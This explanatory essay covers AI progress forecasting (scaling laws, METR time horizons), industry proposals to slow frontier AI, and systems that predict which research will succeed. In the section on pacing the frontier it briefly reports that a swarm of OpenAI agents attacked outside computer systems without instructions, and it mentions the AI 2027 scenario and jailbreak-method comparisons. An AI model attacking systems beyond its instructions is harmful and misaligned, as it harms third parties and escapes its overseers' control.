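Suppose a company spends $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million on three small models and finds removable losses of 1.00, 0.89 and 0.79. On logarithmic scales these points lie on a straight line, and extending the line to $100 million gives 0.63. The company has spent about $1.1 million to learn roughly how well a $100 million model would perform, and it can decide whether to build that model before it orders the chips.

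Scaling laws have changed how developers divide a given amount of compute between model size and training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a law with separate terms for the two, and concluded that developers were building models too large for the text they trained them on. They then trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher and performed better.

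It is harder to show that scaling laws made the budgets bigger. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company accurately forecast the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI made that forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, so it can't have been the reason for starting.

Most of the evidence that forecasts attract investment comes from people who were trying to raise money. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic had pitched investors on a model ten times as capable as any then available, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months. Anthropic also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that predicting human-level AI by 2027 required only "trend extrapolation of straight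 lines", and then started an investment fund based on his forecast. These are documented cases of forecasts attracting capital, but they don't show how much of it would have come anyway from investors who saw that customers were buying.

A scaling law gives the loss for a certain amount of compute, and publishing it doesn't change that relationship. It doesn't give the date when that compute will exist. A dated forecast also needs an assumption about how fast spending will grow, which depends on what investors believe. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made such a forecast in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He wrote that if the scaling laws continue for only a year or two more, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Like Moore's 1965 forecast, this depends on companies continuing to spend.

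### From loss to capability

Customers buy a model for the jobs it can do, and a scaling law doesn't predict the loss at which a model will be able to do a particular job. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has nevertheless argued that loss is the best guide to progress. In November 2026 he published OpenAI's internal loss measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, although they showed competitors where the company stood. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. According to a summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from about 37 percent to 40 and then 47. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities"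 between 0.70 and 0.68.

The same data show that loss can miss large gains in capability. The blogger Zvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the newer model was far more capable. OpenAI made nearly all of its progress in that period through later stages of training and through models that reason at length before answering. Loss then fell steeply in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on little text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

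Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI companies, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* makes the more basic objection that extrapolating a line assumes intelligence lies on a single scale with equal steps. This weakens forecasts like Aschenbrenner's, which ranked models by school grade, but not forecasts of loss. The chip committees had a similar difficulty when clock speeds stopped rising but transistor density kept increasing.

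### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures what models can do in units of human working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. For each model it then fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*).

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, *k* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If *h* is one hour and *k* is 1, the model succeeds on two thirds of half-hour tasks and one third of two-hour tasks.

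In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. Five doublings from there would bring the horizon to about 171 hours, or a month of full-time work. The forecast date for reaching that level depends heavily on the doubling time a forecaster uses.

| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon reaches one month |
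|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's data since 2024 | early 2027 |
| about 4 months | Anthropic's estimate, June 2026 | mid-2027 |
| 196 days | METR's data since 2019 | mid-2028 |

In March 2026 METR found that its method had overstated recent horizons by up to 20 percent. Correcting for this makes these dates a month or two later and the fastest rate slightly slower. A bigger problem is that METR is running out of long tasks. By May it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The trend therefore became hardest to check as it reached the task lengths that matter most for automating research. Even if METR could reliably measure a month-long horizon, a model with that horizon would still fail half of the month-long tasks.

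Companies use METR's trend to describe where they are heading. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* projects that, if the trend holds, AI will be able to do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. OpenAI also defined its research goal partly by how long a task would take a person. But citing a trend is much weaker than planning by it. Intel's designers used Moore's plot to set the number of transistors for a chip they had already begun. An equivalent for METR's trend would be a budget or product schedule that depended on reaching a certain horizon by a certain date, and the public statements of Anthropic and OpenAI are not that specific.

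### OpenAI's automated researcher

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* recounts that in October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave two dates. By September 2026 the company would have an AI assistant that could do research at the level of an intern, and by March 2028 it would have a more capable system that could work as a researcher. The Information called this a "very specific prediction" at the time and credited it to Pachocki. By September 2026 OpenAI was calling the first date a goal, and announced that it had met that goal.

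For OpenAI this forecast is mostly a plan, because the company employs the researchers and buys the chips. The goal seems to have affected what its researchers work on. According to a summary of Heaven (2026), *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, OpenAI made this goal its "North Star" and used it to bring together its work on reasoning, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). This resembles Moore telling his laboratory to double complexity every year.

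OpenAI also decided for itself whether it had succeeded. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. A chipmaker could measure a rival's chip under a microscope, but OpenAI's rivals have no comparable way to check this claim or to know how far behind they are.

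### Do AI timelines fulfil themselves?

The best-known argument on this subject is about *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. In it, companies automate AI research within a few years, and in one of its two endings AI kills nearly everyone. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that presenting frightening outcomes as almost unavoidable makes them more likely. Kokotajlo replied that his team had worried about this from the start, but that companies were already racing towards something similar and the public needed to discuss it. Amodei has made a similar point to Huang's, calling the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling.

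Forecasts could also speed up AI, as they can speed up chips, by making each company hurry because it expects its rivals to. Zvi makes this argument about Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, saying that its strategy of leading the field to set a good example draws others into racing to superintelligence as well as into copying its safety practices.

Defenders of the forecasts can answer that the forecasts only describe a trend. The dates support this defense for METR's horizon. METR first published the trend in March 2025, but the faster growth in its data began in 2024, so companies can't have sped up to follow it. They may still have been acting on other forecasts. Scaling laws had been public since 2020, and by 2024 many people in the industry expected rapid progress, much as many chip executives expected bigger circuits before Moore wrote his article. The defense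 is weaker for *AI 2027* and OpenAI's goal, because both give dates for things that had not happened yet.

Alarming forecasts may also slow companies down. In 2026, Pachocki, who helped set the March 2028 date, was among the first to sign a public request for the means to slow the field.

### The attempt to agree on a slower pace

That request came in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July. Its signatories wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that each was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. An early copy had 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) later counted 1,324. OpenAI endorsed the aim in a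 statement that Zvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge would be enough for companies to coordinate if they were racing only because they expected others to, but not in the prisoner's dilemma that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes.

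In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and argued that companies must slow the rate at which models improve. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without instructions to do so. He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** each company gives outside inspectors access similar to an employee's, so that others can verify what it promises.
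- **Coordination among democracies:** companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some agreements would be legally difficult.
- **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported, and President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. At the end of September, his administration and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

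The most concrete step since October has been Anthropic's postponement of pretraining for its next model by six weeks, from November to January. In late November, Amodei (2026) also called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a speed limit on AI that builds its own successor. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident had prompted the postponement. He considers six weeks very substantial because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time.

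After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using it for research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which suggests he thinks a company could wait that long if its competitors had to wait too. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he describes the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

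On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* adds that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and that the limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Google seems to have kept up its pace of releases. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

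AI companies have also found it harder to allow inspections than to promise them. Zvi writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

The companies have not settled on what to limit, either. Amodei would let a qualified agency set capability thresholds and suggests no values. OpenAI proposes using loss alongside other tests, and Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss a natural measure for such limits. Under a limit on loss, the numbers Pachocki published as a forecast could become the limit. But loss is hard to compare between companies because their data and their models' ways of dividing up text differ. A limit on loss alone would also have allowed nearly all of the progress OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

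## AI systems that predict which research will succeed

Scaling laws and METR's time horizon can be used to forecast how fast AI will improve, but not to choose which ideas a laboratory should work on. Several groups have built AI systems meant to guide that choice. Some predict which topics researchers will combine, others which of two ideas will do better in an experiment, and others what particular scientists will study next. All learn from past research, so their forecasts depend on how success is defined in the training data.

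### Concept networks

Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, treated the AI literature as a growing network. They used keyword software, with manual checks, to pick out about 64,000 concepts, such as "decision tree", from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 AI papers from 1992 to 2020. Each concept is a node. When a paper mentions two concepts together, it creates a link between them with the paper's date.

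The Science4Cast benchmark grew out of a 2021 competition. A model receives 10 million pairs of concepts that no paper had combined as of one, three or five years before 2021, and ranks them by how likely researchers are to combine them by 2021. Later papers provide the correct answers, so nobody has to label the pairs by hand.

The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a random pair that researchers combined above a random pair that they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best models scored up to 0.93 for pairs that would appear in at least one paper, and more than 0.995 for pairs that would appear in at least three.

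Very simple rules also did well. One entry just added together the number of links each concept already had, yet beat some of the machine learning models. So much of what the better models learned was probably that popular topics attract more work. As Krenn and colleagues acknowledge, predicting a link does not show whether it will matter, and a combination that a model can easily predict may not be surprising.

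In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) tried to predict importance by adding citations to the network. They used 21 million papers and about 38,000 concepts from optics and quantum physics. Their model predicts whether a pair of concepts that nobody has combined will receive at least a certain number of citations within three years.

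### One link, from data to score

One of their examples is the link between "neural net" and "single molecule localization microscopy", a way of imaging individual molecules. Two papers from early 2020 combined these concepts. Their citations up to April 2023 were as follows.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 9 | 16 | 8 | 5 | 38 |
| Second paper | 7 | 14 | 16 | 6 | 43 |
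| Link | 16 | 30 | 24 | 11 | 81 |

Suppose no earlier paper had combined the two concepts, so a forecaster at the end of 2019 would have seen an unconnected pair. The model's input is 141 numbers describing the pair at that date, 41 about links and 100 about citations. The most useful single number is the fraction of the less connected concept's neighbours that the other concept shares. If the concepts had 400 and 2,000 neighbours and shared 300, the fraction would be 300/400 = 0.75.

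A neural network turns these numbers into a single score for the pair, say 0.8. The link went on to collect 16 + 30 + 24 = 70 citations by the end of 2022, so it is labeled a success if the threshold is 10 or 50 citations and a failure if the threshold is 100.

To test the model, Gu and Krenn trained it on pairs from 2016 and their citations by 2019, then applied it to 10 million pairs from 2019 and checked the results in 2022. With a threshold of 10 citations, the model's AUC was 0.94. The AUC is the percentage of unsuccessful pairs that a successful pair ranks above, averaged over all the successful pairs. For example, if the model gave the microscopy pair a score of 0.8 and four unsuccessful pairs 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the microscopy pair would rank above three of the four, or 75 percent.

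That is less useful than it sounds, because successes are so rare. The 10 million pairs received an average of 0.029 citations each, so at most 0.29 percent of them can have reached 10 citations. At one cut-off, the model selects 83 percent of the successful pairs and 10 percent of the others. Out of a million pairs, it would select more than 100,000, of which at most about 2,400 would be successes. A researcher would do better to look only at the very top of the list, where pairs received over a thousand times the average number of citations.

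The highest-ranked pairs can also look odd. When Gu and Krenn ranked all the pairs that nobody had combined by January 2023, "renewable energy" and "cancer cell" came first. They call this pair a very high-risk bet. It may have ranked first because the model learned to favour popular terms.

Most of the model's accuracy comes from predicting whether anyone will combine two concepts at all. In a harder test, Gu and Krenn used only pairs that researchers did combine and measured how well the model separated those with at most five citations from those with at least 100. The AUC fell sharply, to just over 0.67, which is still better than guessing.

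Later systems have made modest progress. *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models* (2025) found that information about what concepts mean improves predictions of new links. *Bridging Concepts* (Yoon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to design the input features and build the classifier. It also made the test harder by including more pairs that researchers had combined without attracting many citations. When trained on earlier years and tested on later ones, its system achieved a macro F1 of 0.62 to 0.64, against 0.58 to 0.61 for Gu and Krenn's method. Macro F1 is not comparable with AUC, but guessing would again score about 0.5.

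### Language models that compare ideas

A concept pair leaves out almost everything about how an experiment would work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a set of benchmarks and full descriptions of two ideas, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The model predicted which idea would score better on more of the benchmarks. The correct answer came from a published paper that had tested both.

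OpenAI's GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and allowed to search for related papers, chose correctly for 77 percent of 1,585 test pairs.

A model could score well on such a test simply because its training data included the results. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues ensured that at least one idea in every test pair appeared after June 1, 2024, GPT-4.1's knowledge cut-off, and restricted the search to papers from before that date. *PreScience* (2026), a benchmark built from 98,000 AI papers, also requires test papers to be newer than the model's training data, a condition that many existing datasets don't meet.

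Wen and colleagues also checked whether the system relied on shortcuts. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas had little effect on its predictions. They then had a language model suggest other possible biases and tested for 289 of them. The system passed 255 of these tests, though it somewhat overrated complex or specialised ideas.

The comparison with human experts was much smaller, at 45 pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, taking about nine minutes per answer, and their majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9 percent). The system was right for 29 (64.4 percent). When Wen and colleagues counted only the best expert on each topic, chosen after seeing the answers, the humans got 27, two fewer than the system. The system did worse on these pairs than on the full test set, where it scored 77 percent, so comparing that figure with the experts' 48.9 percent would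 be misleading.

The most convincing test used ideas whose results had never appeared online. The system was right for 21 of 33 pairs of ideas, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence. A bigger test would take a lot of work, because researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea.

Wen and colleagues found that language models without this fine-tuning did no better than chance, but their scoring rule was strict. They asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25 percent, not 50. If GPT-4.1 had been consistent on 70 percent of pairs and right on 51 percent, it would have been right on nearly three quarters of the pairs it answered consistently.

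Newer models show some skill without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose 288 changes to programs for eight tasks, such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. They ran the changes and asked five models to predict each new score from the idea behind the change and the code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82 percent of the changes. Its predictions had an *R*² of 0.49, where 1 would mean that predictions and results lay exactly on a straight line.

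Under a simple statistical model, the idea a forecaster ranks first will on average beat the average idea by √*R*² times as much as the best idea does. Claude Opus 5.5 has an *R*² of 0.49, so the multiplier is √0.49 = 0.7. If the best of many ideas would raise a score by 10 points more than the average idea, Claude's first choice would raise it by about 7 points more. The first choice of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which has an *R*² of 0.38, would raise it by about 6 points more.

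All five models underestimated large changes, and their accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Bansal and colleagues had also asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, which probably made the direction of each change easier to predict than in a real project, where every idea is meant to help. Four of the five authors work for a company called Autolab AI. Even so, they conclude cautiously that the predictions can help researchers decide what to run first but can't replace the experiments.

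### Training on citations

Anyone can look up citation counts without paying for experiments. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them to build 720,341 pairs of papers matched by field and period. Given the titles and abstracts of both papers in a pair, the model reasons about them and predicts which paper has more citations. During training, it receives a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

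The best version was right on 82.7 percent of 1,000 test pairs, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6 percent. It did equally well on papers from 2025, which were too new to be in its training data. It could also predict which of two papers had received better peer-review scores, so it had learned something about researchers' preferences beyond citations.

Tong and colleagues then used a small version of this judge to train another model to read a paper and propose several follow-up projects. The judge compares every pair of proposals, and each proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With four proposals, one that beats two of the other three gets a reward of 2/3.

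Three other language models then compared the trained model's ideas with those from the same model before training. By majority vote, they chose the trained model's idea for 81.5 percent of papers. But when Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the figure was still 73 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the model to score well with a language model judge, and may partly reflect preferences that language models share. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

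### Predicting where scientists will look

*Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) describes a program that predicts which materials researchers will find to have a property, such as ferroelectricity. The program uses a network that includes scientists as well as subjects, in which each paper connects its authors with the materials and properties it mentions. It takes random walks through the network, starting from a paper that mentions the property, then moving to an author or material from that paper, then to another paper by that author or about that material, and so on. If many walks reach a material that nobody has yet connected with the property, somebody is probably well placed to make the connection.

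Their first test used papers available in 2001. For each of three energy-related properties, the program listed 50 materials, and Sourati and Evans counted how many had been reported to have that property by the end of 2018. On average, the lists contained about twice as many correct predictions as those from a method that used only the text of abstracts. The program also ranked scientists by how likely they were to make the discoveries, and for two of the properties, 40 percent of its top 50 published one within a year.

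They also used the method to predict treatments for COVID-19 from earlier research. Within 12 months, 36 to 38 percent of the drugs it chose had entered clinical trials, compared with 10 percent for the text-only method. One was the hormone progesterone, which the walks reached through papers on immunology and on differences between the sexes in disease. Entering a trial shows only that doctors thought a drug was worth testing, so these figures don't measure how many of the drugs worked.

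Sourati and Evans can also reverse the method to find ideas that scientists are unlikely to think of. A number β, between −1 and 1, controls how far the program follows or avoids the crowd. A simplified formula is

score = (1 − |β|) × plausibility + β × remoteness,

where plausibility comes from the scientific text and remoteness measures how far a material is from the people who study the property. Suppose material X has a plausibility of 0.9 and a remoteness of 0.1, while material Y has 0.7 and 0.9. At β = 0, X wins by 0.9 to 0.7. At β = 0.3, Y wins by 0.76 to 0.66.

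As β rose, scientists were less likely to have discovered what the program suggested, and they took longer when they did. The quality of the suggestions declined more slowly. Sourati and Evans scored them with separate physical and biological models, and the average score did not fall much until β reached about 0.4. For some properties, the remote suggestions scored higher than the discoveries scientists had published. The scores are theoretical, not experimental, but they suggest that scientists often crowd into areas where the best ideas have already been found.

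### Attention, results and value

Funders want to know which research will turn out to be true and useful. None of these systems predicts that directly, because their training data doesn't record it.

| Forecasters | What counts as a success | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Krenn and colleagues | A paper mentions both concepts | The combination may lead nowhere |
| Gu and Krenn | The papers collect enough citations | Researchers also cite fashionable or mistaken work |
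| Tong and colleagues | A paper has more citations than a similar one | Important work can go unnoticed for years |
| Wen and colleagues | An idea wins on more benchmarks | The benchmarks may not test what users need |
| Bansal and colleagues | A program's score improves | A small task may not resemble a large one |
| Sourati and Evans | Researchers report a property or start a trial | The drug may not work |

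Measured results are closer than citations to what a funder wants. A method that makes a program more accurate on a good test has achieved something even if nobody reads about it. Citations can accumulate without any such improvement. If five research groups each publish a paper on the same new combination, one after another, and each cites all the earlier papers, they produce 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 citations. That is enough for the combination to count as a success at a threshold of 10, even if nobody outside the five groups reads the papers.

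### How a forecast can enter its own training data

A published list of promising topics can attract researchers, who then write papers, cite one another, and push the topics over the citation threshold. These topics count as successes when the forecaster next collects training data.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally good pairs of concepts, and each has a 5 percent chance of reaching the threshold if left alone. A forecaster with no knowledge recommends 100 of them, and researchers follow the advice often enough to raise the chance for those pairs to 15 percent. On average, 15 of the recommended pairs and 45 of the other 900 succeed. The recommended pairs are three times as likely to succeed as the rest, which raises the forecaster's AUC from 0.5 to about 0.58.

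If the recommended pairs happened to involve popular concepts, the next model will learn from these results that popular concepts succeed, and it will recommend more of them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* calls this an outcome feedback loop, because a decision based on a forecast changes the outcome that later trains the model. Retraining may eventually produce a performatively stable forecast, which is the best forecast for the world that results from publishing it, even if other topics would have been just as good.

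The feedback loop can't explain the test scores reported by Krenn and colleagues or by Gu and Krenn, because their test periods ended in 2021 and 2022, before they published their forecasts. The loop would become a problem if many researchers followed the recommendations and forecasters kept retraining their models on the results.

Forecasts of experiments are less vulnerable, because announcing that one method will beat another doesn't change the result of a fair test. But if a laboratory uses a model to choose which 10 ideas out of 100 to test, it doesn't find out whether the other 90 would have worked. It won't discover that the model wrongly rejected a good idea, so the model may go on rejecting similar ones. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the ideas whatever the models predicted, but a laboratory uses such a model to avoid testing everything.

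A forecaster could measure the effect of publication by keeping some forecasts secret. Suppose it ranks 200 research ideas highly and publishes 100 of them, chosen at random. If 15 of the published ideas and 5 of the secret ones succeed, publication probably caused about 10 of the 15 successes. A laboratory could also test a few low-ranked ideas, chosen at random, to see what it has been missing.

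### Who uses the forecasts

These studies contain little evidence that funders or laboratories act on such forecasts. *Modelling the Structure and Dynamics of Science Using Books* (2015) described very few predictive models of science in use by key decision makers in universities, industry or government. The newer systems are more accurate, but their developers mostly describe possible uses. Gu and Krenn suggest finding joint projects by matching two scientists' interests, and Wen and colleagues suggest that their system could improve automated idea generators. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models can equal or beat much larger ones at choosing the better idea, but it does not measure how much this would help anyone generate ideas.

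The clearest use so far is in automated research. According to Bansal and colleagues, some AI research agents already use a language model's judgement to decide which ideas to test in full, while others avoid it because such judgements are often unreliable. Even an agent that isn't asked for a forecast must choose which experiment to try first, and that choice affects later ones. A laboratory that uses these agents therefore acts on their forecasts, even if it never sees them.

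Sourati and Evans also warn that someone could use their method privately as a "scoop-machine", to reach a discovery before the scientists who were about to make it. They think the problem would shrink if everyone had access to similar systems, as people now do with search engines.

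## Whether AI forecasts could coordinate laboratories

AI research forecasts could coordinate laboratories if the laboratories all acted on one published forecast, as chip suppliers acted on the roadmap, or if each privately consulted the same model and got similar advice. The chip industry mostly met the conditions that a published forecast needs to work, but AI research mostly does not. Private advice requires much less, and could lead laboratories to make the same choices without intending to.

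### Six conditions behind the chip roadmaps

| Condition | Chip manufacturing | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| One agreed measure of progress | Feature size, with density and cost tied to it | Several measures, none of which ranks research directions |
| Parts from different organisations that must arrive together | Yes, for every node | Yes for data centres and some safety work, no for most ideas |
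| A forecast that everyone sees, and knows that others see | A free public document | Some public trends, but mostly private plans and results |
| Suppliers and funders committed to it | Toolmakers, SEMATECH and university funders | To some extent for computing power, hardly at all for research directions |
| Competition that punishes lateness | Yes, especially in memory chips | Yes for more capable models, very little for safety research |
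| Scheduled revision | A full revision every two years | Rare, because companies replace their models when they choose |

The second condition matters most. Chip suppliers needed one another's products, but most AI ideas don't depend on other organisations in this way. A laboratory with a new training method can write the code, run the experiment on its own computers and keep the benefit, whatever anyone else believes. A forecast may persuade more laboratories to try the method, but it won't change whether the method works.

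AI laboratories do depend on others in some ways. A technique becomes easier to use once other people have written software for it, and a large training run needs chips, buildings and electricity at the same time. A forecast of how much computing power the industry will need could therefore coordinate suppliers much as the semiconductor roadmap did. It would probably affect how fast AI develops more than which ideas researchers pursue.

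The roadmap committees could start from a feature size and work out how clean a factory had to be. But nobody can use a target for loss, or for METR's time horizon, to work out what a team improving a model's memory must deliver by next June, because these measures describe only the finished model.

Chipmakers kept secrets, but they told the working groups enough to show which requirements the industry could already meet. AI laboratories keep many results private, especially failed experiments, so a public forecast of research directions would miss much of what they know. A laboratory with better private information would have good reason to ignore the forecast.

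The leading American AI laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that is late falls behind its competitors. This gives them a reason to beat a published date, as chipmakers did, but little reason to finish safety research on time.

### Laboratories that ask the same model

Hundreds of engineers had to meet to write a chip roadmap. Laboratories that use the same few AI models to rank their ideas could end up with similar plans without any meeting or document.

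Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that sharing a model can be harmful even if the model is better than each organisation's own judgement. In their example, two firms each want to hire one worker. Each firm can rank the applicants itself, with errors independent of the other firm's, or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the available applicant ranked highest on its list.

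They prove that sharing the algorithm can do harm if two conditions hold:

- **First choices are worth having:** when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on the same list.
- **Weak rivals help:** a firm that chooses second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because that firm is more likely to have left a good applicant.

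If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would use regardless of what the other did. Yet both firms would be better off if neither used it.

The same method works for research projects. Suppose two laboratories choose among three projects worth 10, 5 and 0. In the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of projects in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. Suppose that factor is 2 for a laboratory's own ranking and 2.2 for the shared model's. The shared model then ranks the best project first 60 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for a laboratory on its own. The table gives the average value of the project a laboratory gets.

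| | Other laboratory uses its own ranking | Other laboratory uses the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory uses its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Laboratory uses the shared model | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each laboratory does better with the shared model whatever the other does, so both use it and get 6.19 instead of 6.21. If the shared ranking puts the best project last, both laboratories miss it. Two independent rankings are less likely to both put it last, even though each is less accurate.

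The loss in this example is only 0.2 percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan also give examples with small losses. In one, three firms choose among four applicants and get about 0.551 each with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, the loss is about 4 percent. They found that sharing does no harm, or even helps, in some other versions of the model, but that in others independent choices produce a gain while shared choices produce a loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a different hiring model and concludes that sharing doesn't pose a grave risk there. It leaves open the size of the loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model.

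Research could suffer more than hiring, because two firms can't hire the same worker but two laboratories can do the same project. If the laboratories in the example keep their plans secret and both use the shared model, they will always choose the same project. If a project done by both is counted only once, the average total value is 7.4, which is 30 percent less than the 10.6 they would get by using their own rankings. The real loss would be smaller, since repeating a project is a useful check and laboratories that give a model different information will get different answers.

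### How similar the suggestions are

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether models suggest the same research. Tang and Yang generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five language models and five ways of organising the work. They started each run with five related papers and asked for something new. They then converted each idea into a point in a mathematical space where texts on similar subjects lie close together, and measured the average distance between ideas in the same research area.

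AI ideas were 0.554 apart on average, 7.5 percent less than the 0.599 for human papers. Mathematics was the only one of the twelve fields without this pattern. Ideas from different models were only slightly farther apart, at 0.570, so laboratories that each bought a different company's model would still get a narrower range of ideas than human papers cover. The gap with human papers was widest for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The other four models were much smaller open ones, so greater capability did not bring greater variety.

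The experiment's design may explain part of the gap. An idea that combines five papers will tend to be nearer the middle of a field than any one of them. The agents could search for more papers, but their ideas stayed closer to the original five than later human papers that cited them did.

The similarity of models' answers is also easy to overestimate. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models' answers to open-ended requests were on average 71 to 82 percent similar. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, object that answers to the same question resemble each other even when they express different ideas. They found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs with different ideas passed the original paper's test for convergence. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this, so the effect is probably real but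 smaller than it first appeared.

In a small pilot, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*) asked one model for a research direction for each of 24 researchers and got 22 distinct ideas. Two pairs of researchers received nearly the same suggestion, in both cases about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis. Only two of the 276 possible pairs matched, but at the same rate a community of 1,000 researchers, which has almost 500,000 pairs, would produce about 3,600 matches.

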